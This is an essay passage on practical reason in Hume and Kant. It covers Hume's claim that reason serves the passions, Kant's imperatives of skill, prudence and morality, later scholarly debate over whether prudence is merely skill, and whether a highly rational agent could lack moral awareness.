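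A more serious objection is that the argument proves too much. In the third book, Hume extends it to volitions and actions, which are not true or false either, and concludes that actions can be laudable or blameable but not reasonable or unreasonable. Suppose the burglar intends to rob an upstairs room tonight, knows she needs a ladder, and owns one, but leaves it at home for no reason. Or suppose she intends to spend midnight both in the house and at the pub, knowing that she cannot. She has made no mistake of fact in either case, so on Hume's account nothing in her conduct is contrary to reason, though most people would call her irrational.

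One reply is that she did not really intend to rob the room. People who want something and see how to get it will usually want the means as well, so the forgotten ladder suggests that she wanted the silver less than she thought. This reply explains many cases. But Hume also says that people often act knowingly against their interest, so he can't assume that our desires are always consistent.

The other reply is to accept the result and say that the burglar is feeble or foolish but has made no error of reason. This is consistent, but it would commit Hume to rejecting even the means-only claim, and scholars still dispute whether he was an instrumentalist. If we say instead that reason requires our intentions to fit together, then falsehood is not the only error of reason, and Hume would need a further argument to show that our final ends cannot be contrary to reason.

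Hume left this argument out when he rewrote Books 2 and 3 of the *Treatise* as the *Dissertation on the Passions* and the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. Millican thinks Hume had most likely seen its problems. Hume may also have wanted the later works to be shorter and easier to read, but he had given the argument twice in the *Treatise*, so its absence from both later works is striking. The argument he kept in the *Enquiry* is closer to the first one. He says there that if we were wholly indifferent to an end, we would be just as indifferent to the means.

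### Calm passions

Most people think they have sometimes overcome a desire by reasoning. A burglar, for example, wants a drink before a job, remembers what happened the last time she climbed drunk, and decides not to have one. Hume's explanation is that we mistake calm passions for reason. Reasoning usually involves no noticeable emotion, and neither do some desires, which we know more by their effects than by how they feel. He lists benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children among these calm passions, along with a general desire for good and aversion to evil. He defines strength of mind as the prevalence of the calm passions over the violent ones, and remarks that nobody has it all the time.

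A calm passion can strongly affect what we do, since "calm" describes only how it feels. This makes Hume's claim that reason is the "slave of the passions" less alarming. When the burglar uses reason to remind herself why she wants to stay sober, reason is serving her passions.

A critic may suspect that Hume's theory is impossible to refute, because whenever reason seems to move someone, he can suppose a desire that nobody noticed. He has a partial defence. A father and a passer-by may understand equally well that a child is hungry, yet only the father goes to find food, because of his affection for the child. But even if a calm desire lies behind every action, reasoning may produce some of these desires. When Clarke's honest man calmly wants to do what is fit, his desire could have come before his understanding of what is fit or arisen from it, and Hume's observation about how desires feel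 does not help us decide which.

### From motives to morals

In the third book of the *Treatise*, Hume uses the result about motives to argue against moral rationalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls this the "Influence Argument" and sets it out as follows.

1. Moral distinctions can influence what people do.
2. Reason alone cannot.
3. So moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone.

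According to the encyclopedia, the conclusion is about reason *alone*. Hume thinks purely rational beings with no feelings could not tell virtue from vice, but reason still has a large role in beings who have feelings.

Hume supports the first premise from experience. People often do things because they believe them to be duties and avoid things because they believe them to be unjust, and moralists would be wasting their time if this were not so. But a belief that a fruit is ripe also influences people when they have an appetite for it. If moral judgements influence people only when combined with a desire to do right, then reason could discover moral truths and the first premise would still hold. If Hume means that moral judgements move people without any such desire, he needs better evidence than the fact that people often do their duty. His own example of the sensible knave seems to count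 against this stronger claim, because the knave appears to know which actions are dishonest and still does them when he can profit.

Perhaps for this reason, Hume adds arguments that don't depend on motives. Some target William Wollaston, who held that wrong actions signify falsehoods. Hume answers in a footnote that if actions were wrong because they caused false beliefs, a thief who climbed through a window with a ladder, taking care not to be noticed, would have done nothing criminal, because he would have deceived nobody. Hume also considers whether immorality might lie in the false judgements behind an action. He replies that nobody thinks a man wicked for mistaking a nasty fruit for a delicious one and then going the wrong way about reaching it, even though he has made both of the mistakes that reason can find in conduct.

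Hume then argues that if reason did discover virtue and vice, they would have to be either relations, like those in mathematics, or matters of fact. Against the first possibility, he describes an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and kills the parent tree. Hume says the relation is the same as when a child murders a parent, since in both cases something destroys what caused it to exist. We blame the child and not the sapling, so the guilt cannot consist in the relation. Clarke could reply that the child knows the parent and chooses to kill, which puts them in a relation that no trees could have. Hume says that the choice only causes the action and does not change the relation. This does not answer Clarke, who was talking about relations between persons from the start. Hume's argument is stronger when he asks the rationalists to say exactly which relation they mean,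 and admits that he cannot refute a theory that nobody has yet explained.

Hume answers the second possibility, that reason discovers vice as a matter of fact, by asking the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. We find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but we find no vice until we notice our own feeling of disapproval. He compares vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which the science of his day treated as perceptions in the mind rather than qualities of objects. A rationalist will say that Hume found no vice because he had allowed only psychological facts to count. Still, the comparison lets Hume explain why murder seems wrong to us without appealing to any special moral fact.

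### Is and ought

Hume closes the section with an observation now more famous than the arguments before it. He says that writers on morality begin in the ordinary way, by proving that God exists or remarking on human affairs, and then he is surprised to find "ought" in every sentence where there used to be an "is". Since "ought" expresses something new, he thinks they should explain how it can follow from statements entirely different from it. A robbery may ruin the owner of the house, but it does not follow that the burglar ought to stay away unless we add a premise such as that one ought not to ruin people.

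Hume says that the step from "is" to "ought" "seems altogether inconceivable", though he does not say outright that no one could ever explain it. He recommends that readers watch for this step. He believes that this small precaution would overturn the common systems of morality and show that reason does not perceive the difference between vice and virtue.

The gap between "is" and "ought" would not overturn Clarke's system, however. Clarke thinks we can see directly that it is fit to save an innocent life, without deriving this from neutral facts, and this premise already contains an "ought" or something very like one. His difficulty is to explain how we see it. The gap also does not establish that reason cannot set ends, because someone could accept the gap and think that reason knows a few basic truths about ends without deriving them from anything.

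### Sentiment and the common point of view

Hume denies that reason alone distinguishes virtue from vice, but he does not conclude that the distinction is unreal or that people may draw it as they like. Millican complains that readers who remember only the "slave" sentence often take Hume for a moral sceptic. In the *Enquiry*, Hume calls people who deny the reality of moral distinctions "disingenuous disputants".

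Hume himself thinks that considering a virtuous character gives us a particular kind of pleasure, and considering a vicious one a particular kind of pain. He anticipates the objection that this would make good wine virtuous, and answers that pleasures differ in kind, which is why nobody calls wine harmonious or says that music has a good flavour. He adds that a feeling counts as moral only when we consider a character "in general, without reference to our particular interest". An enemy's good qualities are bad for us, but we can still esteem them, just as a man with a good ear can admit that his enemy sings well.

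We do not find this easy, because we sympathise much more with ourselves and those near us than with strangers. Hume explains how we correct for this in a passage of the *Enquiry* that Millican quotes. We constantly meet people whose situation differs from ours, and we could not converse with them if each of us praised and blamed only from his own point of view. So we learn to judge from a common point of view, and our language comes to reflect the general interests of the community. Hume admits that our hearts do not entirely follow these corrected judgements, but he thinks the judgements still have a considerable influence on us.

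From this point of view, Hume thinks, we approve of qualities that are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to others. Reason has a large share in moral judgement because we can discover what is useful only by reasoning. For example, the single act of returning a fortune to a miser may do harm, and we need reason to see that everyone gains from a system of property in which people return what they owe. But this conclusion would leave us indifferent if we did not also care about human happiness.

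Hume's standard can also correct accepted opinion. He reclassifies celibacy, fasting and the other "monkish virtues" as vices because, he argues, they do no good and give no pleasure to anyone. The standard also applies to the burglar. Her plan may be flawless and her taste for idleness may rest on no false belief, but people who consider her way of life from the common point of view will disapprove of it, and her fondness for it does not make it less vicious.

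How much people agree from this standpoint is uncertain. Millican notes that everyone can praise courage and condemn rashness without agreeing where one turns into the other, and that Hume and Aquinas could both condemn excessive pride while disagreeing about how much is excessive. Hume thought the agreement was deeply rooted, and says in the *Treatise* that no nation, and no person in any nation, has ever been entirely without moral sentiments, and that only disease or madness could destroy them.

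Hume holds that we call an action vicious because human nature makes us feel blame when we contemplate it. If he is right about human beings, this makes morality secure among them, but it gives up a claim that mattered to Clarke, that the same fitnesses apply to every rational being, including God. A being that reasoned perfectly but had no such feelings would not be moved by our disapproval, and Hume could not accuse it of a mistake in reasoning.

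## Kant's imperatives of skill, prudence and morality

In his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) describes three kinds of rational requirement. Rules of skill are for reaching whatever ends people happen to have, counsels of prudence concern their own happiness, and the moral law binds them whatever they want. Only the moral law rules out an end because it is wicked. On this view, a burglar makes an error of reason if she plans to rob an upstairs room, knows that she needs a ladder, and leaves it at home. Her taste for an idle life at other people's expense can also be faulted as contrary to reason. Hume could find no error of reason in either.

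### The good will and the cool villain

Kant begins by claiming that nothing is good without limitation except a good will. Understanding, wit, judgement, courage and persistence are good in many ways, but they can do great harm if the person who uses them has a bad will. Kant says the same of power, wealth, honour, health and even happiness, which often makes people arrogant.

Kant gives particular attention to self-control and sober reflection, because they seem to be part of a person's inner worth and the ancients praised them unconditionally. His counterexample is a cool-headed villain, whose coolness makes him far more dangerous and also "immediately more abominable in our eyes". He is more dangerous because a calm burglar, for example, will get away with more than a nervous one. It is less obvious that coolness makes him worse. People usually do think worse of a murder in cold blood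 than of one in a rage, perhaps only because the calm murderer had time to reconsider and did not, but in either case his self-control has not made him a better person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* finds two ideas in the phrase "good without limitation": that nothing else is worth having if it means giving up one's moral goodness, and that goods such as intelligence and pleasure are worth having only if they do not require us to give up our moral principles. The cool villain illustrates the second idea. Aristotle would have partly agreed with this view of the villain, since he praised cleverness only when its aim was noble.

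But Aristotle also thought that the villain lacks an intellectual virtue, practical wisdom. Kant puts the fault in the villain's will. Later in the book, however, he says that the will is nothing other than practical reason, because acting on principles requires reason. A bad will is therefore a failure of practical reason too, though not of the part that works out means.

### Rules, counsels and commands

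For Kant, an imperative expresses a command of reason and contains the word "ought" or something equivalent. Only beings who can fail to do what reason requires need imperatives. Human beings can fail because they have inclinations that pull them in other directions. A perfectly good will, such as God's, would do what reason requires anyway, so "ought" would not apply to it.

A hypothetical imperative presents an action as good for some end that a person has or might have. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, without reference to any further end. Kant divides hypothetical imperatives into those whose end people merely might have and those whose end everyone has. Together with the categorical imperative, this makes three kinds, and he gives each several names.

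| | Skill | Prudence | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End presupposed | Any possible end | One's own happiness | None |
| Force | Rule | Counsel | Command, or law |
| Logical label | Problematic (the end is possible) | Assertoric (the end is actual) | Apodictic (the action is necessary) |
| Other name | Technical | Pragmatic | Moral |
| Example | To bisect a line, draw arcs from its ends | Live frugally | Do not make lying promises |

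Kant uses "pragmatic" to mean concerned with welfare. Henschen, in *Kant's Pragmatism*, interprets the word as covering the means to universal happiness as well as to one's own. Kant's examples include a history book from which readers learn how to look after their interests better than earlier generations did.

The wording of an imperative does not always reveal its kind. "You ought not to make a lying promise" might mean only that you will lose your credit if people find out. Kant says it is then a pragmatic precept disguised as a moral one. Hobbes's reply to the Fool was advice of this sort. Kant adds that no example could prove that someone kept a promise purely because it was right, since a hidden fear of disgrace may always have played a part.

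Kant thinks that a categorical imperative can only demand universality, because it depends on no particular end. People should act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that they could at the same time will to be a universal law. He imagines a man who needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, knowing that he never will. Kant concedes that the lie might be compatible with the man's whole future welfare, which is most of what the Fool argued. But if everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the man could not make the promise he has in mind. His maxim therefore fails the test even if he knows that his own lie will not destroy people's trust.

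Allen Wood, who translated the *Groundwork*, suggests that Kant may also have meant to rank the three kinds, so that morality overrides prudence and prudence overrides skill. This fits the book well. If the burglar discovers that robbery is making her miserable, she has a reason to give it up, and once she does, the rules about ladders no longer apply to her.

### The physician and the poisoner

Kant says every science has a practical part, which contains instructions for achieving ends. Whether the end is rational and good "is not the question here". A physician has precepts for making a man thoroughly healthy, and a poisoner has precepts for killing him reliably. Kant considers the two sets of precepts of equal worth to the extent that each achieves its purpose perfectly.

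Kant's qualification limits the comparison to the doctor's and the poisoner's instructions, leaving aside the two people and their ends. Both sets of instructions draw on much the same knowledge of drugs and doses, which gives no reason to prefer curing to killing. Aristotle had made a similar point about crafts, in which a deliberate error is better than an accidental one. Kant extends the point to every skill people can learn, including, as he later made clear, managing other people.

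Kant then observes that parents, not knowing what ends their children will have, make them learn many things that might be useful for all sorts of purposes. He complains that parents are so anxious about this that they usually neglect to form their children's judgement about which purposes are worth having. The complaint makes sense only if such judgements can be right or wrong. A defender of the ends claim could agree with Kant that the same skill can serve to cure or to poison, and add that reason gives no further grounds for choosing between them. Kant holds that a poisoner who measures the dose perfectly satisfies one requirement of reason but violates another.

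Kant therefore accepts the separability claim, at least for skill, and rejects the means-only claim. He argues that the moral requirement comes from reason and that reason can move people to obey it, but this argument is much more controversial than his point about poisoners.

### Why willing the end includes willing the means

Kant asks how each kind of imperative is possible, that is, how it can bind the will. He thinks the answer is easy for imperatives of skill. Whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means that are in his power, if reason has decisive influence on his actions. Kant calls this proposition analytic, meaning that it is true because of the concepts it contains, like the proposition that a triangle has three angles.

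Kant reasons that to will an end is to think of it as something I will bring about. I am then already thinking of myself as its cause, and a person causes something by some means, so the concept of willing an end contains the idea of using means to it. The burglar can wish that the silver would fall into her lap without intending to do anything, but if she has decided to get it, she has decided to act. Kant uses the same contrast to explain the good will, which he says is not a mere wish but the summoning of every means in our power, even if the effort fails.

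Analyzing concepts is not enough to find the means to an end. I learn from geometry that I can reliably bisect a line by drawing two arcs from its endpoints, and Kant thinks that geometrical truths are synthetic, meaning that they add something the concepts do not contain. But once I know that this is the only way, it is analytic that if I fully will to bisect the line, I also will to draw the arcs.

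The argument seems to make imperatives unnecessary, because if willing an end always included willing the means, nobody could fail to will them. Kant's condition about reason avoids this problem. The proposition describes a perfectly rational agent, who always wills the means, but it is an "ought" for human beings, who sometimes do not.

A burglar who merely liked the idea of robbing an upstairs room did nothing irrational by leaving her ladder at home. If she had decided on the robbery and knew she needed the ladder, reason did not influence her enough. She can put this right by fetching the ladder or dropping the plan, because, as Kant points out, we can always escape a precept about means by giving up the aim. Kant can therefore criticise her for forgetting the ladder without implying that she ought to rob the house.

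The working paper *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* gives the example of a man who is determined to lose twenty pounds and concludes that he can do it only by giving up chocolate. He cannot consistently stay determined to lose the weight while refusing to give up chocolate, so he judges that he must give it up. Because he still badly wants chocolate, he experiences this necessity as a demand. On this reconstruction, the "ought" comes from the man's own will, not from a separate rule requiring him to take the means to his ends.

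This explains why someone who does not like chocolate would not feel the same necessity as a demand. But it assumes that an agent ought to be consistent, and Korsgaard argues in *How We Can Be Free* that Kant was mistaken about what makes hypothetical imperatives binding.

Kant's principle is also limited to indispensable means. If the burglar could use either a ladder or the drainpipe, neither is indispensable, and the principle does not help her choose between them. It does not help her compare methods that might not work either, and these are usually the only methods available to people seeking happiness.

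### Why nobody can command us to be happy

According to Kant, we can safely assume that every human being has happiness as an end by natural necessity. Counsels of prudence might therefore seem to bind people more tightly than rules of skill, since nobody can escape them by saying that he does not care about the end. Kant says they would be just as analytic as rules of skill if we could say definitely what happiness is.

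Kant understands happiness as a maximum of well-being in one's present condition and in every future one, but people learn only from experience what contributes to it. Riches, he says, may bring a man worry, envy and intrigue. Greater knowledge may only sharpen his view of evils he cannot avoid, or add new needs to the desires that already trouble him. A long life might turn out to be a long misery. Even good health is uncertain, since physical weakness has often kept people from excesses that perfect health would have allowed. A man would have to be omniscient to know what would make him truly happy.

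Kant concludes that imperatives of prudence are, strictly speaking, advice rather than commands. Examples are advice to watch one's diet, live frugally, be polite and restrain oneself, because experience shows that these habits promote well-being on average. He calls happiness an ideal "not of reason but of imagination".

Two difficulties are mixed together here. The first is that we cannot foresee all the consequences of our actions. Omniscience would remove this difficulty, but the difficulty affects skill as well as prudence, since a physician cannot be certain that a treatment will work. The second is that a person who wants to be happy can never, according to Kant, say definitely and consistently what he wants. The physician does not have this problem, because he knows what a recovered patient would be like even when he cannot cure the one he has. The second difficulty is the better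 reason for treating prudence separately from skill. If I have no definite idea of the end, the concept of willing it does not contain the idea of any definite means, so the analytic argument does not apply.

Hobbes had inferred that, because our future desires are uncertain, everyone has reason to gather power. Kant's remark about riches gives some reason for caution about this inference, since resources that are useful for almost any purpose can still make their owner's life worse.

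Near the beginning of the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that reason is a poor instrument for happiness. If nature had made us to be happy, he says, it would have left the choice of both ends and means to instinct, which would have been more reliable. He observes that people who devote a cultivated reason to enjoying life often envy those who live closer to instinct, and he takes this as evidence that the real purpose of reason is to produce a good will. The argument assumes that every capacity of a living thing exists for the purpose it serves best, which is hard to accept now. Without that assumption, the evidence shows that reason serves happiness badly, but not that it has some other purpose.

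In a footnote, Kant distinguishes two senses of "prudence". Worldly prudence is skill in influencing other people to use them for one's own ends. Private prudence is the insight to combine all these ends for one's lasting advantage. Worldly prudence, he says, gets its value from private prudence, and someone who has only the worldly kind is clever and sly "but on the whole imprudent". An example would be a swindler who can talk anyone into lending him money but ends up friendless and in hiding. Hume similarly criticized knaves who give up their peace of mind for trinkets.

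Neither kind of prudence is a moral virtue. If the swindler arranged his life better and retired comfortably on other people's savings, Kant would have to call him prudent in both senses, though Aristotle would not have called him practically wise. Aristotle had kept the agent's lasting advantage and goodness together, but Kant assigns the first to prudence and the second to the moral law.

### German teaching on prudence before Kant

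Kant's word for prudence is *Klugheit*, which Nelson notes can suggest amoral or immoral cleverness. According to *Klugheit, praktische Vernunft und Moral*, ancient and medieval philosophers understood prudence broadly, as the capacity to act on the best reasons, including moral ones, while modern philosophers have often narrowed it to the pursuit of one's own long-term good. The German writers of the early eighteenth century held a conception somewhere between these two.

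Christian Thomasius (1655–1728), a jurist at Halle, wrote a handbook of "political prudence" that taught readers to give good counsel to themselves and others in every kind of society. He also distinguished counsel from command, as medieval theologians had long done. Christian Wolff (1679–1754), whose system dominated German universities in Kant's youth, defined prudence as the ability to find the best means to an end. Bacin (2019), in *The Error in the Groundwork*, points out that Wolff called the act of finding such means a counsel. So Kant was using a term his readers already knew when he said that prudence gives counsels and not commands.

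Other writers defined prudence similarly. Christian August Crusius, a critic of Wolff, described it as skill in choosing and applying good means to one's own final ends. Alexander Baumgarten, whose textbooks Kant used in his lectures, assigned ends to wisdom and means to prudence, much as Aquinas had left the choice of basic ends to something other than prudence. Kant seems to have started with the same idea of prudence. *Prudential Reason in Kant's Anthropology* (Kain, 2009) quotes student notes from 1772–73 in which Kant describes prudence as the capacity to choose the best means to our happiness.

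Kant's more basic objection was that Wolff, in his "universal practical philosophy" of willing in general, did not ask where motives come from. Wolff treated all motives as the same sort of thing and compared only their amounts. If that were right, a moral motive would differ from a desire for comfort only in strength or quantity, and enough comfort could outweigh a duty. Kant wanted to distinguish between motives that come from reason alone and those that come from experience.

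Bacin explains that once Kant had removed the pursuit of happiness from morality, he needed some other ability to determine what a person's happiness consists in. In the *Groundwork*, he gives this task to prudence, along with finding the means to happiness.

### Kant's correction

Kant changed the scheme within a few years. In the *First Introduction* to his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), which he left unpublished and replaced with a shorter one, he argues that most so-called practical propositions are theoretical ones in another form. Take the problem of finding the lengths of a lever's arms at which a given force will balance a given weight. The solution contains only the theoretical truth that the lengths are inversely proportional to the force and the weight, though it looks like an instruction. Advice about happiness likewise states how contentment comes about in beings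 like us, and adds that we can bring it about ourselves.

On this view, "practical geometry" is not a separate science, and surveying is a use of geometry. Only moral principles make up a practical philosophy of their own, because only they tell us what to do without first telling us what causes what.

Kant then corrects what he calls an error in the *Groundwork*, where he had called rules of skill "problematic imperatives". He now thinks this expression contains a contradiction, presumably because an imperative expresses necessity, while "problematic" means merely possible. He says he should have called them technical imperatives, or imperatives of art. He now puts the rules of prudence under this heading too, because he regards prudence as skill in using free human beings, and even one's own dispositions and inclinations, for one's purposes.

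This is close to the worldly prudence Kant described in 1785, but now a prudent person also manages himself as he manages others. The footnote also gives a reason to keep "prudence" as a separate name. The physician's rules presuppose that we know what health is, whereas someone seeking happiness must also work out what happiness would be for him, and he has not chosen this end arbitrarily.

The published Introduction omits this last point. Kant lists household management, farming, statecraft, the art of conversation, rules of diet, the general doctrine of happiness and the mastery of one's inclinations, and says they all contain only rules of skill. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he calls all imperatives except the categorical one technical.

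### Is prudence only a kind of skill?

Bacin is not impressed by the correction as Kant states it, because Kant does not explain where the contradiction lies and had already used the word "technical" for rules of skill in 1785. Bacin argues that the important change is in the status of prudence.

1. In 1785 prudence had two tasks, which were to settle what one's happiness consists in and to find the means to it.
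2. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant gives the task of settling the end to maxims, the general principles that each person adopts for himself.
3. The precepts of prudence are then left with finding means to an end that the person has already settled, as rules of skill do.
4. So there is no longer any structural difference between prudence and skill.

Prudence then differs from skill in general only in requiring knowledge of how people behave in society rather than knowledge of nature. Bacin supports this with Kant's later definitions. In a draft for the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant calls prudence the skill of using free beings as means to one's own purposes, without mentioning private prudence. In his *Anthropology* (1798), he says that people reach full skill at about twenty and full prudence at about forty, and again explains prudence as the use of other people. He also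 begins to write of "skill and prudence" together as what people rely on to secure their well-being.

These later definitions are good evidence that Kant had come to think of prudence mainly as a way of handling people, but weaker evidence that he had stopped connecting it with the agent's own happiness. Wilson, in *La Antropología de Kant como Klugheitslehre*, reads the *Anthropology* as a theory of how to use other people for one's own ends, but holds that the purpose is still happiness. Nagl-Docekal, in *Klugheit*, finds that prudence in Kant's political writings means the rational calculation of self-interest. A writer who says "skill and prudence" may think the two are closely connected, but he may equally use both words because he thinks they mean different things.

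The dates of the texts also weaken Bacin's argument. The *Critique of Practical Reason* already divides imperatives into moral laws and "mere precepts of skill". If Kant wrote the *First Introduction* after it, as scholars usually suppose, then he still thought prudence deserved a separate name after adopting the twofold division. Bacin suggests that Kant may have written at least part of the *First Introduction* earlier, but leaves the question open. Whatever the dates, the footnote shows that Kant could class prudence as technical while distinguishing it from other technical skills. He may have left this distinction out of the published Introduction because he was dividing philosophy into theoretical and practical parts there, and skill and prudence belong to the same part. Bacin considers this explanation and replies that the twofold division returns in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where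 practical philosophy is the subject. The reply is fair, but a short list of the main kinds of imperative need not include every subdivision.

Kant's lectures on education, however, suggest that prudence still has some part in settling ends. As Nelson describes them, Kant puts the teaching of prudence between training in skills and moral education, and says that it turns a person into a citizen. The pupil learns to direct society towards his own aims, but also to adjust those aims to society, which involves more than finding means to them. Nelson takes this as evidence of a second kind of prudence in Kant, a judgement sensitive to circumstances that helps people apply moral and political principles. But Kant's student Friedrich Theodor Rink compiled the lectures from notes and published them only in 1803, so it is hard to know when Kant held these views.

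Other scholars place the difference elsewhere. Bacin reports that Thomas Sturm denies that precepts of prudence are essentially about causes and effects. Bacin objects that nothing in Kant supports this denial. Pierre Aubenque thought that Kant had made prudence entirely a matter of skill, and that its rules differ from other technical rules only because their end is indefinite. This seems a large exception. Happiness is no easier to define if a person's maxims determine the choice of end.

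Kohl (2017), in *The Normativity of Prudence*, addresses a different puzzle, namely how Kant can treat precepts of prudence as rules about what we should do, yet assign them to theoretical knowledge of nature. Kohl argues that the precepts count as theoretical knowledge because they concern what causes happiness, and that they bind us because, as creatures with senses and needs, we desire happiness unconditionally.

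Bacin is probably right about the precepts themselves. A rule for winning over a night watchman has the same form as a rule for picking a lock, and both depend on knowing what causes what. But if Kohl is right about the desire for happiness, the burglar relates differently to her two ends, burglary and happiness. If she gives up burglary, rules about locks and watchmen will no longer concern her, but she cannot stop wanting to be happy, even if she often changes her mind about what that would involve.

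## Whether Kant thought a highly rational agent could lack morality

Kant thought that a poisoner who measures the dose perfectly still violates a requirement of reason. His theory allows for a poisoner who knows this and does not care, since Kant plainly believed that people can be both clever and wicked. It is less clear whether he thought someone could reason superbly about ends and means without any idea that morality exists. In the 1780s he argued that the moral law applies to every rational being with a will, and that all human beings are aware of it. But in a note to a book of 1793, he seems to allow for a very rational being that is unaware of it.

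### The man before the gallows

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant imagines a man who says he cannot resist his lust when he has the chance to satisfy it. Kant asks whether the man could control himself if he were going to be hanged immediately afterwards on a gallows outside the house, and obviously he could. Then the man's ruler orders him, under the same threat, to give false evidence against an honourable person the ruler wants to destroy. The man may not dare to say what he would do, but Kant thinks he must admit that he could refuse. The man judges that he can because he is conscious that he ought to, and so discovers a freedom he would not otherwise have known about.

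Prudence explains why the man says he would control his lust, since he fears death more. It does not explain why he says he could refuse to give false evidence, because fear of death now gives him a reason to lie. Hume could still attribute this answer to some other desire, such as a calm benevolence towards the victim or a horror of shame. Kant needs the man to think he could refuse even without such feelings, and the example does not exclude them. The man's belief that he could refuse also does not prove that he could. But the example makes it plausible that ordinary people recognize a demand that conflicts with their strongest interest.

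Kant thinks this recognition takes no special intelligence. He describes a man whose policy is to increase his fortune by every safe means. The man holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. Hobbes's Fool would keep the money. Kant says that even "the commonest understanding" can see that this policy could not be a universal law, because if everyone could deny a deposit that nobody could prove, there would be no deposits. A man who cared only about his fortune could follow this reasoning as a prediction about what would happen to deposits, but he would need something more to see it as a reason to give the money back.

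Kant calls our consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason" because it forces itself on us, though we cannot derive it from anything we already knew, such as that we are free. Since he starts from the moral law instead of arguing for it, he has little to offer someone who reports no such consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he does not seem to be writing mainly for a sceptic who doubts that she has any reason to act morally.

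In the *Groundwork*, however, Kant claims that even the most wicked scoundrel, "if only he is otherwise accustomed to use his reason", will wish he were honest and kind when someone shows him examples of these qualities. His inclinations prevent him from changing, and he wishes to be rid of them. Kant argues that this wish cannot come from another inclination, because the scoundrel expects no gratification from it, only a greater worth as a person.

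Kant expects any scoundrel who uses his reason, whatever his temperament, to wish he were a better person. As a generalization this is doubtful, since some scoundrels seem to despise honest people as fools. The wish to think better of oneself may also be a desire like any other. But because Kant ties the wish to the use of reason, he seems to think that practical intelligence brings moral awareness with it, at least in human beings, though not good conduct.

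### Politicians and devils

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant contrasts the moral politician, who practises political prudence within the limits of morality, with the "political moralist", who makes up a morality to suit the statesman. The political moralist's three maxims are to seize what he can and justify it afterwards, to deny responsibility for his crimes, and to divide and rule his opponents. Machiavelli's prince might do all of this, but Machiavelli does not pretend that such conduct is right. Kant concedes that if there were no freedom and no moral law, the art of managing people would be the whole of practical wisdom.

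Kant finds evidence of moral awareness in the political moralist's excuses. He says that people would not dare to base politics openly on prudence alone, and that they honour the concept of right even while they invent hundreds of ways to evade it. But a ruler with no moral awareness would make the same excuses if his subjects had some, as Machiavelli's advice about appearing virtuous implies, so the excuses are better evidence of the subjects' moral awareness than of the ruler's. Kant also remarks that great powers are embarrassed when the political moralist's maxims fail, not when they are exposed, which makes it more likely that the excuses are only for show.

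Kant's remarks on a nation of devils are about what prudence could achieve without good intentions. Some people had objected that human beings are too selfish for a republic, which would need citizens as good as angels. Kant replies that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, "if only they possess understanding". The devils all need general laws in order to survive, but each is secretly inclined to make an exception for himself, as Hobbes's silent Fool is. They need a constitution under which their hostile aims check one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no such aims. Kant says this does not require anyone to improve morally. He expects good government to lead to good moral education, not the other way round.

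Nelson takes the example as evidence that prudence has a constructive role in Kant's philosophy, because it can connect people's interests before morality does. This fairly describes the devils' laws, but the devils themselves remain hostile. Unlike the pupil in Kant's lectures on education, they have not learned to adjust their aims to society.

Kant says that the devils' problem must have a solution, but does not describe one in detail. Their laws need an enforcer, who will also be a devil. Later in the same work, Kant says that only force can establish a state in practice, and that whoever has power will not let the people dictate laws to him. He adds that reaching peace by political expediency takes a great deal of knowledge and that the result is still uncertain. The well-ordered nation of devils is therefore more a possibility in principle than a prediction, but that possibility still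 supports the separability claim. It also implies that we can infer little about people's motives from their good public behaviour.

### From freedom to the moral law

In the last part of the *Groundwork*, Kant starts from freedom and tries to establish that the moral law applies to every rational being, which observations of scoundrels could not show.

1. A will is the power of a rational being to cause things. It is free if it can do so without outside causes determining it.
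2. Causes operate according to laws, so a free will must have a law too. Otherwise its choices would be random.
3. This law cannot come from outside, or the will would not be free. The will must therefore give itself the law, which Kant calls autonomy.
4. A will that gives itself the law acts only on maxims that could also be universal laws, and this is what the categorical imperative demands.

Kant concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same." A will "under" moral laws must be one the laws apply to, whether or not it obeys them, since otherwise nobody could freely do wrong.

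Step 4 is the hardest to accept, because a free agent might adopt the law of always pursuing her own greatest satisfaction. In the *Critique*, Kant says that any principle based on an object of desire depends on what happens to give us pleasure or pain, so a will that follows it gets its law from nature. If we set aside every such object, only the form of a law is left, and that form is universality. A critic can reply that someone who decides to follow her desires has still made the decision herself. Kant would then have to explain why a free decision needs a basis independent of desire.

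Kant also has to show that rational beings are free. The *Groundwork* argues that no reasoner can regard its own judgements as controlled from outside, because it would then have to attribute them to an impulse and not to reason. Every rational being with a will must therefore act under the idea that it is free, and Kant thinks the laws of freedom apply to such a being as if its freedom had been proved. The argument is persuasive for judgements about what is true, but a being might regard its judgements about means as its own while accepting that its ends come from its desires.

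Kant noticed that he might be arguing in a circle, assuming freedom to explain morality and then deriving morality from freedom. He tried to escape the circle by saying that we belong both to the world we perceive and to an intelligible world behind it. Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he still held that freedom and the moral law imply each other, but said that our knowledge begins with the law because we are not directly conscious of freedom. If so, we cannot tell from a being's intelligence alone whether it is free. We would need to know whether it is aware of the moral law.

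### The most rational being in the world

The 1793 note is in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone*, where Kant describes three predispositions to good in human nature. Animality covers self-preservation, reproduction and the need for company, and requires no reason. Humanity, in Kant's special sense, is the self-love of people who judge their own happiness by comparing themselves with others. They want equality at first and later superiority, which can lead to envy and spite. This predisposition uses practical reason, but only to serve other motives. Personality is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient motive in itself, and it is the only predisposition that rests on reason that can move the will by itself.

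In the note, Kant explains why he counts personality separately. He says that if a being has reason, it "by no means follows" that the mere fitness of its maxims to be universal laws could determine its will, "at least, not so far as we can see". He thinks even the most rational mortal being might need motives that come from objects of desire. It might reason perfectly about the greatest sum of these motives, and about the means to the end they determine, "without ever suspecting the possibility" of an absolute moral law. Kant adds that if the law were not given to us from within, no amount of reasoning would have produced it or won us over to it.

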